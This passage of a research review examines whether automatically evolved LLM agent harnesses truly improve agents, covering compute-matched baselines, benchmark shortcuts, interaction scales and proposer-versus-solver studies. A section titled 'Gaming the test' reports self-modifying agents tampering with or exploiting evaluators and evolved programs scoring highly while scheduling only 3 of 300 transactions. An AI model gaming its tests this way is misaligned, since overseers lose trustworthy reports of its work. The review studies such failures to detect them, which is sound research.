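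*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) kept the test tasks on a server that the proposer could not reach until it had chosen its final harness. The study tested five models as proposers on four kinds of task, in 111 scored runs. The revisions did help on the test tasks, but unevenly. Claude Opus 5 closed 63% of the gap to a perfect score on questions about office documents, and 29% on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Terra closed at most 14% on either. All the seed harnesses were deliberately simple, so these gains may not show how much a proposer can improve a well-developed agent.

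In most runs, the final test score was lower than the best validation score during the search. This could be due to selection optimism, where the best score is chosen partly because of luck, or to harder test tasks. Ursekar and colleagues could not tell which was responsible.

### Which gains carried over

Tian and colleagues found gains on unseen tasks in two benchmarks. On DeepPlanning, the search raised Qwen3.5-4B's score by 0.143 on the tasks used in the search and by 0.133 on 72 held-out tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, the larger model, gained 0.056 and 0.119. On WebArena-Lite, where the agent carries out tasks on websites, the larger model gained 0.088 on 117 unseen tasks. The unseen tasks came from the same benchmarks as the tasks used in the search, so these results are weaker evidence than RRSI's that the revisions generalize.

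Much of the improvement came from repairing faults in how the agent worked. The 4B model had often repeated the same command or run out of steps without producing a plan. After evolution, it delivered a plan on 90% of held-out tasks, up from 55%. The plans themselves were hardly better. On held-out tasks that the model could finish both with and without the harness's added parts, the score differed by only 0.022. On WebArena-Lite, the most useful edit kept the last two web pages in the context instead of only the last one.

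RRSI's final checks and Sol's higher decision limit resemble these repairs. An agent that stops too early or fails to check its output will probably do so on many kinds of task, and the fix can be written without mentioning any particular one. But an edit this general can also hurt performance on many tasks, as may have happened when Sol replaced its earlier replies with a short notebook. The search must also test edits well enough to reject the harmful ones, which the ARC-AGI-3 study did not attempt.

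Repairs of this kind can raise the score only so far. On DeepPlanning, an undelivered plan scores zero, so the overall score is r × q, where *r* is the share of plans delivered and *q* is their average quality. On the search tasks, the evolved 4B agent had r = 0.88 and q = 0.33. Even if it delivered every remaining plan at that quality, its score would rise by only about 0.04, so any larger gain would have to come from better plans.

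## How much of the gain is extra computation or benchmark shortcuts?

An evolved harness can raise a score without being better designed. It may just use more computation on each task, for example by making the agent try three times and choose the best result. Doing the same with the original harness could give that improvement without a search for a new one. The harness may also contain a shortcut, a rule that works only because of a regularity in the benchmark. If most correct fixes in a benchmark are a few lines long, telling the agent to write short fixes will raise its score there but may lower it on a project that needs longer ones.

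Testing on held-out tasks can't rule out extra computation or benchmark shortcuts as the source of the gain. Extra computation helps on new tasks too, and a shortcut works on any held-out tasks that share the regularity it exploits. It is more useful to give the original harness the same compute budget as the evolved one, and to test the evolved harness without its shortcuts.

### Equal budgets on Terminal-Bench

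Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared four ways of spending five attempts per task. (This is a different group from the one that developed the Huxley-Gödel Machine.)

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the original harness and picks one.
- Sequential refinement also keeps the original harness, but each new attempt starts with a summary of the last one.
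- Harness evolution attempts all the tasks, revises one harness that they share, and repeats.
- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task after every attempt at it.

The first two are forms of test-time scaling. For harness evolution, the researchers used AHE but turned off the agent that looks up the methods of other coding agents, so that any gain had to come from the system's own runs. Every method started with a harness whose only tool ran commands. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of the benchmark with 28 of its 89 tasks repaired.

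In one condition, the agent never saw the benchmark's tests and had to judge its own work. In the other, it saw the test results after each attempt, and the system could use them to choose the final answer. The averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini were:

| Method | Without tests | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
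| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness; GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, the pass@1 column is an unfair comparison for harness evolution, because parallel sampling's figure counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The pass@5 column is a better comparison. Harness evolution still comes last there, but it trails parallel sampling by only 3 points, which could be due to chance.

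Sampling needs five attempts at every future task, a disadvantage this table leaves out. An evolved harness can be reused without further search, so harness evolution could be the better choice if its gains carried over to new tasks. To test whether they do, Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 others, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the number of rounds with Opus didn't help either.

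This result is strong evidence against a large gain, but with only 34 test tasks, a real improvement of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The study also used a reduced form of AHE, with one attempt per task in each round instead of two.

The edits may explain why so little carried over. In harness scaling, many of them recorded the solution to one task, such as the correct version of a program to install or the columns to read in a particular dataset. The edits in harness evolution were more general, such as reminders to produce the required file early, but a group of hard tasks remained unsolved.

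### What counts as an equal budget

Wang and colleagues matched the number of attempts but not the number of tokens, and they left out the computation used to edit the harness. Counting it would make harness evolution look worse, so the omission doesn't weaken their main conclusion.

The measured advantage of evolving programs over sampling them independently can depend on whether the budget is counted in programs or tokens. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, studied systems that evolve programs for problems in computing and geometry. Researchers usually compare such systems with independent sampling by giving both the same number of programs. But a model that revises an earlier program has to read it first, along with part of the archive, so each evolved program used about six times as many tokens as an independent one.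 With equal token budgets, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of problem and search method. In the other three, it was 23–28%. All three involved the same geometry problem, where repeated edits to a good solution kept improving it. The comparison ended while evolution was still improving, so a larger budget might have increased its lead.

Smaller studies disagree about whether extra computation explains the gains. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) found a statistical tie between the evolved harness (65.7%) and the original (64.2%) at equal budgets on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. *Parthenon Law* (2026) attributes a legal agent's gains to saved procedures rather than extra computation. On the paper's ten hardest tasks, one agent's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 55.8%, but that figure tracks the best version so far, so it could not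 have fallen.

### When retries can replace a better harness

Another way to measure the value of extra attempts is to give both the original and evolved harnesses many of them. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Elicitation or Expansion?* with harnesses from Meta-Harness. On LawBench, where the model predicts the criminal charges in a case, the evolved harness led by 25 points with one attempt, but by only 3 points with 64. With the original harness, the model could already solve most of the same cases occasionally, and the evolved harness made it solve them more reliably.

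That reliability is still useful because sixty-four attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer among them, whereas a harness that gets it right the first time doesn't need such a check. Recognising the right answer is often possible for code with good tests, but not for legal predictions.

Editing the harness can sometimes fix a failure that many retries can't. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. For a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original harness used its second search to repeat the question and never reached the page it needed in 128 runs. The evolved harness searched for the name it had found in the first step, reached the page in 125 of 128 runs, and answered correctly in 122.

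But this example isn't typical of the hard questions in HotpotQA. With 128 attempts, the original harness solved 70.7% of them, while the evolved harnesses solved between 70.7% and 73.2%. When Kim and colleagues ran a new search focused on hard questions, the model answered them correctly more often, but the share it could solve at least once stayed at 73.2%.

### Long games, where revising the harness helped

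Wang and colleagues got very different results on ARC-AGI-3. Each agent started with a version of VISTA, a strong harness for these games, and had up to 2,000 actions per game. In one condition the harness stayed fixed while the agent learned from its attempts. In the others, the agent could also revise its notes, or its notes, skills and tools, while playing. The average RHAE scores on the 25 public games were:

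| What the agent could revise | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Notes, skills, tools and automatic rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

One game involved matching symbols that could be rotated or mirrored. When Terra could revise only its notes, it misread the symbols and tried one combination after another. It was still stuck on the second of six levels when the run ended after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it made small programs that read the pixels exactly and compared the symbols in every orientation. It finished all six levels in 256 actions.

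The budget and RHAE both count only game actions, so an agent can improve its score by writing a program that searches for a solution before it moves. The gain from 43.3 to 77.5 may therefore include a lot of extra computation. Opus also completed more levels, averaging 6.2 out of 7.3 per game with the fully editable harness and 4.5 with the fixed one, so the gain didn't come only from using fewer moves.

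A second set of games, five tasks from EdgeBench, provides a stricter comparison because both methods had 12 hours, including any time spent revising the harness. In each task, the agent wrote a program to play a game such as NetHack or manage a simulated theme park. Revision raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Scores were higher with revision in 7 of the 10 comparisons. The benefit was smaller and less consistent than on ARC-AGI-3.

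Wang and colleagues suggest that these games suit harness revision because they leave plenty of room to improve, have unfamiliar rules and give frequent feedback. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, a model with a command tool can already solve most of the tasks within its ability. The games are also long enough for a tool to save more work than it takes to write. In ARC-AGI-3, Opus wrote about 11 tools per game and used them 132 times.

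In the games, each agent revised its harness for the game it was playing, so the edits didn't have to work anywhere else. This is much easier than writing one harness for many games, which produced only a small and uncertain held-out gain in Lehmann and Vahdati's study. The game results support revising a harness during a long task, but they don't show that the revised harness would help with the next task.

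### Dividing a gain into three parts

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method (HDA) to estimate how much of a gain comes from computation and how much from shortcuts. It compares four agents with the same base model: one with the original harness H₀, one with the evolved harness H\*, and two built for the comparison.

The first of these, H_scaled, is the original harness given about as much computation per task as the evolved one uses. If H\* makes ten times as many model calls as H₀, H_scaled might attempt each task ten times and take a majority vote. If H\* uses no more computation than H₀, H_scaled is just H₀.

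The other, H_neutral, is the evolved harness with its known shortcuts disabled. A language-model agent searches the harness and its run records for shortcuts such as stored answers or rules fitted to the benchmark's statistics, then makes the smallest edit that disables each one. A person reviews these edits and the method chosen to match computation.

With S for the score on the search tasks, HDA calculates:

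T = S(H_scaled) − S(H₀), the gain from test-time scaling

O = S(H\*) − S(H_neutral), the gain from overfitting

G = S(H_neutral) − S(H_scaled), the remainder

The three add up to the total gain, S(H\*) − S(H₀). O is a lower bound on overfitting because the audit may miss some shortcuts. Missed shortcuts stay in H_neutral and inflate G, so Ding and colleagues treat G as an upper bound on the improvement that could generalise.

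One of their SWE-bench Verified results shows how this works. With Meta-Harness, the small model Qwen3-4B gained 27.1 points on 48 search tasks, or 13 more tasks solved:

| Part | Comparison | Share of gain | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Give the original harness three attempts instead of two | 23% | 3 |
| O | Remove a warning about large fixes from the evolved harness | 23% | 3 |
| G | What remains | 54% | 7 |

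The evolved harness made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original, so the researchers allowed a third attempt. The warning appeared when a fix added at least 12 lines, deleted at least 8, or contained too much repetition. These limits came from the search tasks, where successful fixes were usually small. The remaining gain came from edits such as telling the agent when a command had not changed any files, which should help on almost any programming task.

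The bounds are approximate. A third attempt adds 50% more computation, slightly more than the 44% the evolved harness added. The comparison also counts a task as solved if any attempt passes, although a user without the hidden tests couldn't always tell which one did. Both choices raise T and lower G, so G could be too low. Removing a shortcut could also damage a useful part of the harness, which would make O too large. With only 13 tasks to divide, moving one task changes a share by about 8 percentage points.

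### The results across 25 settings

Ding and colleagues applied HDA to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and framework, using Meta-Harness, AHE and SkillOpt, which edits only a written skill. The search score rose significantly in 21 of them. In those 21, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and test-time scaling for 14%, leaving 32% that neither explained. The two together accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21.

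These averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Averaging the significant results within each benchmark gives:

| Benchmark | Settings | O | T | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (finding varied connections between ideas) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

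ALFWorld and LiveMath make up 13 of the 21 settings, so the overall figure of 54% reflects these two benchmarks as much as harness evolution.

LiveMath has an especially obvious pattern. Of the 35 search questions, 21 had an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result was possible, and this option was always the right answer. All three frameworks found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code to select the option, SkillOpt made it the default choice, and AHE added an instruction to favour it. The pattern also appears in the held-out questions, where Qwen3.5-0.8B with its evolved harness answered all 53 questions of this type correctly, but only 22 of the other 71.

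On CREATE, the score rises when an agent gives more good and varied answers. One evolved harness for Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 model calls per question. Running the original harness more often reproduced 49% of its gain. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, running the original harness more often worked better than using the evolved one.

### A harness that stopped calling the model

The most extreme shortcut appeared on ALFWorld, where Meta-Harness raised Qwen3.5-0.8B's success rate on the search tasks from 0% to 100%. The harness grew from 66 to 503 lines of code, and its final version never called the model.

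Claude Opus 4.8, the proposer, had turned the harness into an ordinary program for solving ALFWorld tasks. A table listed likely places for 47 kinds of object, such as a countertop or dining table for a tomato, and rules matched the fixed wording of the instructions. The program took objects to the fridge to cool them and to the microwave to heat them. It chose each action from the list the simulation offered.

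The agent also succeeded in 93.3% of the held-out games, which included task types that were not in the search. This is excellent generalisation by the usual standard, but the held-out games use the same objects, wording and rules as the search games, and Opus may already have known the benchmark from training. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would handle a real kitchen, or even a simulation with different wording.

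A program like this could still be valuable to someone whose work actually follows such fixed rules, since it is fast and costs almost nothing to run. But S(M, H) no longer depends on M, so replacing Qwen3.5-0.8B with the best model available would not change the score.

### Comparing a gain with a constant answer

An agent may improve a lot and still do no better than a trivial method. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) ran four studies with small models and fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance. They used GEPA, which evolves prompts, so their results cover only the prompts in the harness.

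In one study, Qwen3-14B scored 20.3% on questions about people's age and survival with its reasoning mode off and no evolved prompt. Two evolved harnesses raised this to 54.0% and 54.5%, a gain of about 34 points. On a separate set of questions, they gained 30 and 32 points. But the best constant answer scored 53.9%. Asked whether a person would survive for ten years, the model with either harness answered "Yes" at least 94% of the time, and "Yes" was right in 84% of cases.

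The search may have learned only which answer was more common, and nothing about survival, although Xu and Chen did not establish the cause.

Other gains passed the same check. One task was to label sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Always answering "neutral" scored 58.0%. Two small models scored 61.5% and 63.5% without evolved prompts, and between 73.9% and 77.8% with them. Xu and Chen planned this comparison in advance, and the gain held up on both sets of questions they kept out of the search. The evolved prompts made little difference on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. On the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, three of four searches kept the original prompt.

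Their work began with an error that repeated testing had failed to catch. An earlier search seemed to have improved a small model, and the gain appeared again on new questions. The researchers later checked the inputs, compared the scores with simple baselines, and found that the program calling the model had included the correct answers in the conversation. The second test hadn't revealed the mistake because it used the same program.

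### Gaming the test

A shortcut like the one in LiveMath produces correct answers by an unintended route. Programs can also get high scores for answers that are wrong or incomplete. Self-modifying agents have gamed their tests this way. The invalid scores from STOP's rewritten programs are an early example, and Xu and Chen cite several reports of self-improving systems that tampered with or exploited their evaluators.

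A search keeps whatever scores well, so programs that exploit a fault in the scoring can spread through an archive without any agent intending it. Oved and colleagues found this in a search for programs that schedule database transactions. The highest-scoring program scored about five times as high as independent sampling, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used the same trick. Once the researchers required every program to schedule all 300 transactions, the evolutionary method's lead over independent sampling fell to 2%.

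Keeping the tests where the agent can't access them, as AHE does, doesn't help when a test accepts a bad answer. Catching that requires inspecting the winning programs or separately checking their output.

### The gains that remain

SWE-bench Verified has the largest share of unexplained gain, at 90%, but that share may not all be general improvement. For Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, HDA found no overfitting or extra computation, so it assigned the whole gain to G. Both harnesses then did worse than the original harnesses on 50 held-out tasks. The gains during the search were only four and six tasks, and some of that may have been selection optimism, which HDA doesn't remove. Auditing the harness also can't show whether it helps the model recall solutions from its training, a known problem with this benchmark.

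The results for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B are more encouraging. Their harnesses also improved held-out scores, and the most useful edits repaired general faults. One edit reported commands that had changed nothing, and the other caught replies that the agent's software couldn't read. Tian and colleagues found the same kinds of repair on travel-planning tasks.

Another fair objection is that extra computation can be a real improvement. A harness that automatically checks each answer twice is worth having if this prevents serious mistakes, and T shouldn't count against it. The search may also have found a use for the computation that the user would not have tried. T measures only what simple repetition can achieve, so if a harness uses the same computation more effectively, the difference counts toward G.

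A gain from extra computation costs money on every run, and users can often get it without paying for the search for a new harness. The gain may also shrink for someone who already makes several attempts at each task, because the new harness would duplicate something they already do. A repair such as the better second search in HotpotQA is more likely to keep its value, because repeating the old procedure never reached the missing page.

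## What would it mean for two gains to multiply rather than add?

A harness repair may still help when a better model arrives, or the better model may no longer need it. Finding out takes four scores, one for each pairing of a weak or strong model with an old or new harness:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | a | b |
| Strong model | c | d |

The new harness adds b − a to the weak model's score and d − c to the strong model's. The interaction is the difference between these gains:

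I = (d − c) − (b − a) = d − b − c + a

Grouping the terms differently gives (d − b) − (c − a), which is how much more the better model adds with the new harness than with the old one. The gains are additive if I is zero. The model and harness are complements if I is positive and substitutes if I is negative.

The gains are multiplicative if the harness raises both models' scores by the same ratio, so that d/c = b/a. Then d = bc/a, and

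I = bc/a − b − c + a = (b − a)(c − a)/a

This is positive whenever both changes help on their own, so gains that multiply are always complements when measured in points, and two real gains can't be both additive and multiplicative. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) make the same point for epidemiology in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, where they explain that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on some scale. Saying only that a model and a harness interact is therefore almost uninformative.

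### One result, four verdicts

In an invented example, a new harness lifts a weak model from 20% to 30%. A strong model scores 40% with the old harness. Its expected score with the new one depends on which effect stays the same for both models:

| Effect that stays the same | Size for the weak model | Prediction for the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 10 points | 50% |
| Ratio of scores | 1.5 times | 60% |
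| Ratio of odds (successes per failure) | 1.71 times | 53.3% |
| Proportional cut in failures | 12.5% fewer (80% to 70%) | 47.5% (failures fall from 60% to 52.5%) |

If the strong model scores 51%, the two improvements are correctly described as complements when measured in points or failures, and as substitutes when measured in ratios or odds.

In real data too, a combined effect can fall between adding and multiplying. VanderWeele and Knol give the risk of lung cancer as 0.11% for people with neither asbestos exposure nor a smoking habit, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone, and 4.50% with both. That 4.50% lies between the 1.51% predicted by adding the separate effects and the 5.79% predicted by multiplying them.

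The right scale depends on the purpose. In another of their examples, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is larger in the first group, but 100 doses cure three more people in the first group and five more in the second. Likewise, someone who can give only one of two models a new harness, and wants to solve as many extra tasks as possible, should compare the gains in percentage points.

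Points are less suitable for questions about underlying ability. Loftus (1978) argued in *On interpretation of interactions* that psychologists care about the probability of a correct response only because it reflects something they can't observe, such as memory, and that they must specify how the two are related before interpreting an interaction. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) illustrate the problem in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* with a 100 km car journey. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

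A crossover, in which a change helps in one case and hurts in the other, is the only kind of interaction that remains under every rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. Such a rescaling cannot turn a gain and a loss into equal effects. In Live-SWE-agent, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when it could write tools, but GPT-5-Nano did worse.

### Long tasks and small error rates

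The choice of scale matters a lot for long tasks. Suppose a task has *t* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the whole task. The agent then completes the task with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the length of task that an agent completes with probability *s*:

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

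Now let the weak model fail on 2% of steps with the old harness, and let a better model and a better harness each halve the failure rate:

| Improvements | Failures per step | 50-step tasks solved | 200-step tasks solved | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 36% | 2% | 34 steps |
| Either one | 1% | 61% | 13% | 69 steps |
| Both | 0.5% | 78% | 37% | 138 steps |

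On 50-step tasks, adding the two gains predicts a score of 85%, but the actual score is 78%, so the improvements look like substitutes. On 200-step tasks, adding them predicts 25%, but the actual score is 37%, so the same improvements look like complements. The actual score exceeds the additive prediction on tasks longer than about 96 steps. Each improvement doubles the task length completed half the time, and the two together quadruple it. A benchmark of short tasks and a benchmark of long ones could therefore support opposite claims about the same model and harness.

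The table assumes that the harness halves any model's failure rate. An automatic check that caught a random half of all errors would do this. But if the check caught only the errors that the better model no longer makes, the combined failure rate would stay at 1% and the length at 69 steps, and the two improvements would be substitutes on every scale. A strong model might also make better use of the check's warnings, and the combined length could then exceed 138 steps. Length is a useful scale here because gains in length that don't multiply suggest that the two improvements affect each other's errors.

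Real agents don't follow the step model exactly. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99%, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Part of the reason was that earlier mistakes in the context made new ones more likely, so preventing one error can also protect later steps. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

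Agents can also recover from errors, which the step model rules out. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it can't be used to measure how often agents recover, but it suggests that a harness could prevent some failures by making agents act on such evidence.

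*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it. The tasks that models completed 80% of the time were 4 to 6 times shorter than those they completed half the time. If every task had the same constant failure rate per minute, they would be only 3.1 times shorter. Toby Ord proposed a constant rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), but later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate falls during a task.

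Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates at different lengths can't establish this. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early, and those that remain are easier on average. The failure rate then seems to fall even if it is constant within each task. Running each task more than once gives extra information. With a constant rate λ, the chance that two runs of length *t* both succeed is

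e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−λ(2t))

which equals the chance of one success at twice the length. Zhao applied a version of this test to public data on five frontier models. In the older of two releases, the results counted against a falling rate, while in the newer one they depended on how the researchers had obtained the human times. Both findings need assumptions that the data can't check. It is therefore uncertain how a halved error rate would change the length of task a real agent can complete.

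### Ceilings and floors

A score can't exceed 100%, so a strong model that starts at 95% can't gain 10 points from any harness. This ceiling effect makes a better model and a better harness look like substitutes. The practical ceiling may be much lower if some tasks are faulty or far too hard. A weak model that can't produce a valid command may score zero with either harness. This floor effect hides any small improvement and makes the harness look like a complement to the stronger model.

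SWE-bench results show how hard it is to recognise a ceiling. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The stronger models may have needed less help from the harness, or there may have been few solvable problems left. The odds of solving a problem were about 2.3 times higher with the best harness than with the worst for Sonnet, but only about 1.3 times higher for Opus, so the 100% limit on scores is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the survey covers fewer harnesses for Opus and combines two versions of the model, and either could have changed the range.

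*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, compared scores with neither, either or both of two parts of a harness, a set of skills and a component called "meta". With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the parts added 22 and 26 points separately. Together they added 9 points less than the sum of those gains, a shortfall that could have been luck. With the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, they added 47 and 54 points separately but only about 50 together, 51 less than the sum. The paper suggests that the remaining tasks were too difficult. The two parts may instead have supplied the same missing information, and the four scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Similar doubts apply to teams of agents, whose gains reportedly level off once a single agent scores about 45%.

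A study with more models can have the same trouble. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested five harnesses, including their own, called Mingbird, with four small models on 18 tasks. These are three of their measures of how much the harness mattered, in points:

| Model size (billions of weights) | Best harness minus worst | The same, without mini-swe-agent | Mingbird minus its best rival |
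|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 65 | 53 | 46 |
| 1.9 | 60 | 29 | 25 |
| 3.7 | 79 | 79 | −6 |
| 4.7 | 78 | 32 | 7 |

Without mini-swe-agent, the first measure shows no clear trend with model size. Including it makes the measure seem to rise, but mini-swe-agent's scores stayed near the floor because most of the models couldn't keep to its reply format. Mingbird's lead shrinks largely because a rival harness improved quickly and Mingbird had little room left to improve. With the largest model, Mingbird and another harness, goose, both had perfect scores on eight tasks. The jump at 3.7 billion parameters may be because that model comes from a different family from the other three. Wang and Huang conclude that they can't tell from their data whether harnesses matter more or less as models grow.

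### A design that could settle the question

Testing whether the gains add or multiply requires, at minimum, running every model with every harness on the same tasks, none of which guided the revisions. Both models must use the same new harness, because if each evolves its own, the experiment also measures how well each one writes harnesses. The test needs more than one pair of models, preferably from at least two families, because a single pair may differ in much more than general ability. The same design works when the stronger model is a further-trained version of the weaker one.

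A trial run can show whether the tasks leave room for improvement in all four pairings. Researchers should also decide in advance how to exclude failed runs. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three harnesses with each of five models on general-assistant tasks, with three attempts at each, after publishing the hypotheses. On the harder tasks, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst harnesses was 14 points if runs affected by a software fault counted as failures, and 28 points if they were excluded. On the easier tasks, excluding those runs shrank the gap from 13 points to 3. One harness had different tools from the other two, so the effect of its design is uncertain.

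Equal computation needs a definition too. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for evaluating teams of agents, lists six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to tools or checkers. Since no experiment can match all six, researchers should declare before seeing the results which ones they will match. The method credits a gain only if the simpler system used at least as much of the declared resources. Each pairing of model and harness needs this check, because a new harness may double one model's token use and barely change another's.

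Repeated runs matter more here than in a comparison of two scores, because the interaction combines the errors of four scores. With 89 independent tasks per pairing and scores near those in the invented example, the 95% interval for the interaction is about 19 points either way. That is too wide to distinguish an additive result of 50% from a multiplicative one of 60%. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way would take about 1,300 tasks per pairing. Using the same tasks in every pairing and averaging several runs usually help, but scores can vary widely between runs. When Wang and Huang repeated one unchanged setup, its average score moved by up to 23 points.

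A small study can also miss interactions. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five harness parts with one small model on HotpotQA. Adding the parts' separate effects predicted the scores of left-out combinations better than a formula that also included an interaction for each pair of parts. The interactions may have been small, or 32 average scores may have been too few to estimate the formula's 16 quantities.

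Researchers also have to choose the scale before seeing the results, or they can pick whichever one gives the answer they want. Points are suitable for measuring how many more tasks an agent will solve, and length for measuring how long a task it can finish. Starace reported gaps in points but tested the interaction in odds, so the two results answer slightly different questions. VanderWeele and Knol recommend almost always reporting both additive and multiplicative measures. Publishing all four scores makes this easy and lets readers check any other scale.

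## Do stronger models gain more from rewriting their procedures?

A model that improves its own harness has to write useful revisions as proposer and make use of them as solver. A strong model may write better revisions but have fewer mistakes left to fix, so it isn't obvious which models should gain most.

The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict. In one, mid-strength models often gained the most, and it hardly mattered which model wrote the revisions. In the other, the stronger model in each of two families gained more, and one of the weaker models made its own harness much worse.

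### Measuring the two abilities separately

In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had one model (the proposer) revise the harness of another (the solver). They used seven models as proposers and six of these as solvers. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (500 requests that require several calls to real online tools) and SkillsBench (86 tasks in 11 fields, such as data analysis and audio).

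On SWE-bench and SkillsBench, the proposer could edit only the skills, which the solver could load when it needed them. On MCP-Atlas, the proposer could also edit the prompt and add to the memory. The system used every revision without first testing whether it raised the score.

Let H(f, e) be the harness that results when proposer *e* learns from the runs of solver *f*. The gain for this pair is

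gain(f, e) = S(f, H(f, e)) − S(f, H₀)

where H₀ is the seed harness. The two abilities are then

updating(e) = average of gain(f, e) over three solvers

benefit(f) = largest gain(f, e) over three proposers

In both cases, the three models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. The agent worked through the tasks in batches, and each task counted only once, before the proposer had seen it, so knowing a task's answer could not raise the score on that task. But the overall score includes early tasks, which the solver attempted with a harness that had hardly changed, so it probably understates the value of the final harness.

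The updating scores, in percentage points, were:

| Proposer | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

The best and worst proposers never differed by more than 3.1 points, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, came first on SkillsBench. One SkillsBench task involved counting events in a log of computing jobs. Without a skill, Opus did not filter out one kind of event and scored 0.67. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill for the task, and both skills had the same five steps. Opus got full marks with either one.

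Lin and colleagues conclude that developers should spend money on a better solver rather than a better proposer. The results support this for the final score. Even with its best proposer, Qwen3-235B scored at least 18.6 points lower than Opus with its worst.

These results are weaker evidence that all the models write equally good revisions. On SkillsBench, the 3.1-point gap is eight passes in 258 attempts. Luck could easily produce that gap, but it could also hide a real difference of the same size. Gains on MCP-Atlas and SkillsBench averaged only about 2 points, so a 3-point gap between proposers is larger than the typical gain.

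### Which solvers benefit

Each cell below gives the solver's benefit in points, followed by the score it started from with the seed harness:

| Solver | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +4.4 (from 3.6) | +1.0 (from 3.6) | +5.8 (from 0.0) |
| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 (from 20.7) | +4.3 (from 25.0) | +1.1 (from 4.7) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +15.8 (from 26.2) | +7.0 (from 28.0) | +7.0 (from 0.0) |
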